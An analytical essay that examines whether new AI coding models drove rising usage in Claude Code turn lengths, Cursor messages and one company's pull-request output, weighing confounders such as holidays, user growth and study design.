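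### The longest turns in Claude Code

Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Its seven-day average rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The long turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each release, and Anthropic argued that a pure capability effect would have produced jumps. It credited several other causes, including users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It also concluded that existing models could already work more independently than people let them.

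The argument assumes that people switch to a new model quickly, because gradual uptake turns a jump into a slope. How far a percentile moves during the switch depends on the shape of the tail. In Jellyfish Research's data on Claude Code sessions, the length rises from 27 minutes at the 99th percentile to 94 at the 99.9th, which roughly means that doubling a length cuts the number of longer sessions to a quarter. Suppose turns follow that rule, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes on the old model and 45 on the new one, and a share p of turns uses the new model. Then:

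99.9th percentile = √[(1 − p) × 25² + p × 45²]

| Share of turns on the new model | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile, in minutes | 25 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 36.4 | 45 |

If a tenth of all turns moved to the new model each week, the line would rise for ten weeks without a jump, and the model would have caused the entire increase.

The users who most affect this metric probably adopted the new model quickly. People who let an agent run for an hour tend to be enthusiasts, and enthusiasts try new models in the first few days. If they produced nearly all the very long turns and switched at once, the percentile would jump even though most traffic was still on the old model. The seven-day average wouldn't hide a large jump. The line rose by about 1.4 minutes a week, so a sudden gain of 10 minutes would look like seven weeks of growth in a single week, though a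 gain of 2 minutes could easily go unnoticed. The smooth line is therefore decent evidence against a large effect in the first week, whether on everyone or only on heavy users, but much weaker evidence against an effect that built up over a month or two.

A new model is likely to lengthen turns only after a delay, because a more efficient model shortens them at first. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. If a job that took Sonnet 30 minutes took Opus 15, users would have to assign jobs more than twice as large before turns got longer. Jellyfish Research also thinks turns lengthen only after users have explored what a new model can do.

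Jellyfish's chart is a poor guide to how turns change in the weeks after a release, because its line for Opus 4.7 begins in mid-March, a month before the model's public release on 16 April. Some customers may have had early access, or the chart's labels or dates may be wrong.

Anthropic's chart also has almost no data from before the September 2025 releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code 2.0, because it starts late that month. Part of the autumn rise could be people gradually learning to use those two products. Opus 4.5 is the only major release with a good stretch of data before and after it.

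From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people went back from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. User growth alone could explain the decline. Anthropic's February study puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes, down from a peak of just over 45. Under the same rule for the tail, newcomers who never ran a very long turn would lower the figure from 45 to 42 if they accounted for 13% of all turns. That share is plausible, since newcomers made up half of all users after the doubling.

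This dilution probably also held the percentile down while it was rising, because Claude Code was already gaining new users quickly in the autumn. The longest turns of established users may therefore have grown by more than the chart shows.

The timing of the decline fits the return to work better than the end of the doubled limits. A trailing seven-day average would include no days with doubled limits after 6 January, yet it stayed high until the middle of the month. Offices reopened on 5 January, so the average would first cover a full week of work around 11 January.

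Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the end of the chart as a rebound and attributes it to Opus 4.6. In its text, Anthropic mentions only the decline. The study came out on 18 February, less than two weeks after Opus 4.6, so a seven-day average provides little more than one independent data point for the new model.

Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that the longer runs were useful, but it doesn't help much with attribution, because staff may have had new models well before the public.

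The best test would split the percentile by model and follow people who signed up before September. Anthropic would need its full logs for this, because even a large sample may be too small. Its later study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, or 1.7 sessions per person. Few people would appear both before and after a release, and each month would contain only about 57 sessions in the top thousandth.

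### Messages per user in Cursor

Melas-Kyriazi reports, in his account of the study with Sarkar, that average weekly messages per user rose by 44% between July 2025 and March 2026 at 500 companies that use Cursor. Messages requesting simple work rose by 22% and those requesting complex work by 68%. Developers first used the new models for more of the same kind of work, then moved on to harder tasks after four to six weeks. Melas-Kyriazi describes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as step changes and presents the growth as evidence that better AI increases demand for AI.

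If every message falls into one of the two classes and both growth rates are per user, complex work rose from about 48% to about 56% of messages. This is a real shift, though smaller than readers might expect from the 68% growth rate.

The account describes no comparison group, so the counterfactual for each company is its own level of use in July, which makes the 44% hard to interpret. The period starts more than four months before the release of Opus 4.5, and steady growth of 4.7% a month would produce a 44% increase over eight months without any new release. At that rate, use would have risen by about 23% before Opus 4.5 came out and by another 17% afterward. Cursor has since described the 44% as growth that followed the model improvements of late 2025, although the figure also includes growth in the months before them.

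The calendar probably inflates the figure too. July has short working weeks in many countries, while March 2026 had no major holiday because Easter fell in April. A per-user average excludes people who are away all week but includes those who work only two days and send fewer messages. If this lowered July's figure by 5%, the underlying rise would be 37%. Cursor's productivity index has a worse starting point, because it is set to 100 in the first week of January. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since then. If activity that week was 30% below normal, an index of 290 would mean that edits had only doubled from their normal level.

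The delay of four to six weeks is the study's most interesting result for attribution because it would explain why there is no jump in the data at each release. But the delay coincides with the holidays and the return to work. Four to six weeks after Opus 4.5 is 22 December to 5 January, and the same period after GPT-5.2 is 8 to 22 January. Developers put off large projects in December and start them in January whatever models they have. Comparing these weeks with the same weeks a year earlier, if Cursor has comparable data, would show how much of the delay comes from the calendar.

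Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, roughly from mid-February. That is twelve weeks after Opus 4.5, well beyond the reported delay, and just after Opus 4.6. Complex work may have begun to grow around New Year and then accelerated as companies changed how they worked, which is how Melas-Kyriazi explains the delay. The growth may also have come from Opus 4.6 or changes to Cursor. A single chart of totals can't distinguish these explanations.

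Documentation rose by 62%, architecture by 52% and code review by 51%, but work on user interfaces rose by only 15%. An extra working day or general enthusiasm would raise all of these by similar amounts, so the uneven growth suggests that the work itself changed. Interface work may have grown by more than 15%, because a better model might need fewer messages to finish the same screen.

Cursor use rose in every industry in the study, so a cause specific to one industry is unlikely. The largest gains were in media and advertising (54%), software (47%) and finance (45%). Melas-Kyriazi suggests that finance firms are in an arms race and that media companies have found new opportunities. These are guesses about why finance and media gained more than other industries, and they don't explain the growth in the others.

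Competing products may also have affected the data at the end of the window. From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled its off-peak limits for everyone except Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The offer didn't apply inside Cursor, so it could have drawn some developers to Claude Code, in which case Cursor's figure understates the growth in their use of agents.

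### A company that set out to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used Cursor and Claude Code each month.

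Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. A change in staff doesn't explain the increase, because the average for the 246 developers active in both periods rose from 22.9 to 49.3.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. The sample was the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted AI. Adopting AI raised output by about 12%, and output rose further as a developer accumulated AI-written code. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 1.43, occurred among both AI users and non-users.

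For adoption alone, a regression with month effects gives a rise of 22%, while the two estimators designed for staggered adoption give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. By early 2026 almost everyone had adopted AI, so these two estimators had few non-adopters left for comparison.

He and colleagues then tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after each model release:

log(pull requests) = developer effect + month effect + b × AI user + c × log(1 + past AI-written lines) + d₁ × AI user × Sonnet 4.5 + d₂ × AI user × Opus 4.5 + d₃ × AI user × Opus 4.6 + error

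Each release term is 0 until the first complete calendar month with the new model and 1 from then on, so d₂, for example, measures a change on top of d₁. The month effects account for anything that changed everyone's output in a given month, such as a holiday. A separate regression has a placebo term that starts in August 2025 instead of the three release terms.

| Term | Estimate | Change in output | p-value |
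|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, from October | +0.16 | +18% | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5, from December | −0.01 | −1% | not significant |
| Opus 4.6, from March | −0.25 | −22% | 0.16 |
| Placebo, from August | +0.09 | +10% | 0.20 |

None of the estimates is significant at the 5% level, and the placebo estimate is larger than the estimates for two of the three releases. But the test can't support the conclusion that the new models had no effect on output.

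The main problem is that after Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use, giving 61 monthly observations in total. The p-value of 0.16 implies a standard error of about 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 45% to a gain of 10%. The study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if Opus 4.6 had raised AI users' output by about 65% relative to everyone else's.

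Those 36 developers may also have been using AI. The logs cover only Cursor and Claude Code, and the company introduced its own agents near the end of the study. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. A developer who switched to an in-house agent would count as a non-user with unusually high output. This would push the estimate for Opus 4.6 down and could explain why it is negative.

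The month effects remove the influence of holidays and company-wide pressure, but they also remove any benefit of a new model that reached AI users and non-users alike. Suppose AI users' output rises by 25% after a release, and non-users' output rises by 20% because review bots running on the new model approve their changes faster. The month effect absorbs the shared 20%, so the release term records only about 4% (1.25 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.04).

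The term for past AI-written lines can also absorb part of a model's effect. If Opus 4.5 led people to hand over more work, their accumulated lines would grow faster, and the regression would attribute the extra output to experience. At the estimated coefficient of 0.024, a tenfold increase in accumulated lines is associated with about 6% more pull requests. Controlling for use only tests whether the same amount of past use became more productive after a release.

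The logs don't record which model anyone used, so He et al. treat each release date as the earliest possible exposure. Developers moved to each new model over several months, so a term that assumes everyone switched in the first full month blurs any real effect. The term for Opus 4.5 also includes any effect of GPT-5.2, which came out in December and was available to developers in Cursor until the company dropped it in February.

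He and colleagues chose August 2025 as a placebo month without a model launch, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in its first week. The placebo term also stays on until April 2026, so seven of its nine months come after Sonnet 4.5. The estimate of +0.09 could therefore partly be the effect of real releases. A cleaner placebo would use an earlier month, such as April 2025, and stop the data before the next release, although few developers at the company were using AI that early.

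In one check, He and colleagues compared the months before and after each release for all developers, without month effects or a comparison group. The false release in August seemed to have effects as large as the real ones, because output was rising so steadily that almost any date looked like a turning point. Cursor's 44% could have the same problem, since it also compares a later period with an earlier one while use was growing.

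### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The announcement itself seems to have had little effect. AI adoption leaves only a rise of about 10% after June 2025 unexplained.

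The company's code review process changed much more. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer still handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Faster approval could explain part of the factor of 1.43 that everyone shared, because a developer who isn't waiting for a reviewer can start the next job sooner. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure wouldn't reveal code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

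Spending on AI is a poor substitute for these measures of output. The average developer's spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. For someone who used Opus throughout, the price per token fell by two thirds, so the same rise in spending would mean 60 times as many tokens.

### Causes that fit all three studies

Each study has confounders that the others lack, so comparing them narrows the list of explanations:

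| Possible cause | Longest turns in Claude Code | Messages in Cursor | Pull requests at one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing experience with agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to experiment over the holidays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubled limits in late December | Yes, for individual subscribers | No | No |
| Cheaper Opus or higher limits | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely, as developers had no token budget |
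| Influx of new users | Yes | Possibly | No, the same 246 developers doubled their output |
| The company's own target | No | No | Yes |

The promotions and the price cut can't be the common cause, since output also rose at a company where developers could already use as much AI as they wanted. New users can't be the common cause either, and one company's target can't explain growth at 500 other firms. The remaining candidates are better models, growing experience and the free time many programmers had in December.

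A larger and less experienced group of users explains the decline in Claude Code's longest turns after mid-January better than worse agents or less interest among programmers. Output at the company was climbing steeply in those months, mostly with Claude Code, and complex messages in Cursor grew fastest soon afterward. Both measures would probably have weakened if agents had become worse or programmers had lost interest.

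Anthropic's smooth line and Cursor's delay both suggest that people took weeks to change how they worked after a release. The company's data also suggest this, since output followed the amount of AI use more closely than the number of months since a developer started. This is consistent with users gradually discovering that a model like Opus 4.5 made harder work possible, but also with people who had been practicing since the summer getting steadily better with whatever model they had. The holidays are less likely to explain the whole rise, because Claude Code's longest turns had been growing since the autumn.

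He and colleagues doubt that even a log of which model each developer used would separate the two explanations, because people adopt new models in the same months that they start using agents more. An employer could separate them by withholding the new model from a randomly chosen group of developers for eight weeks. Both groups would gain the same experience in that time unless the new model led people to use agents more, and that extra use would be part of the model's effect.
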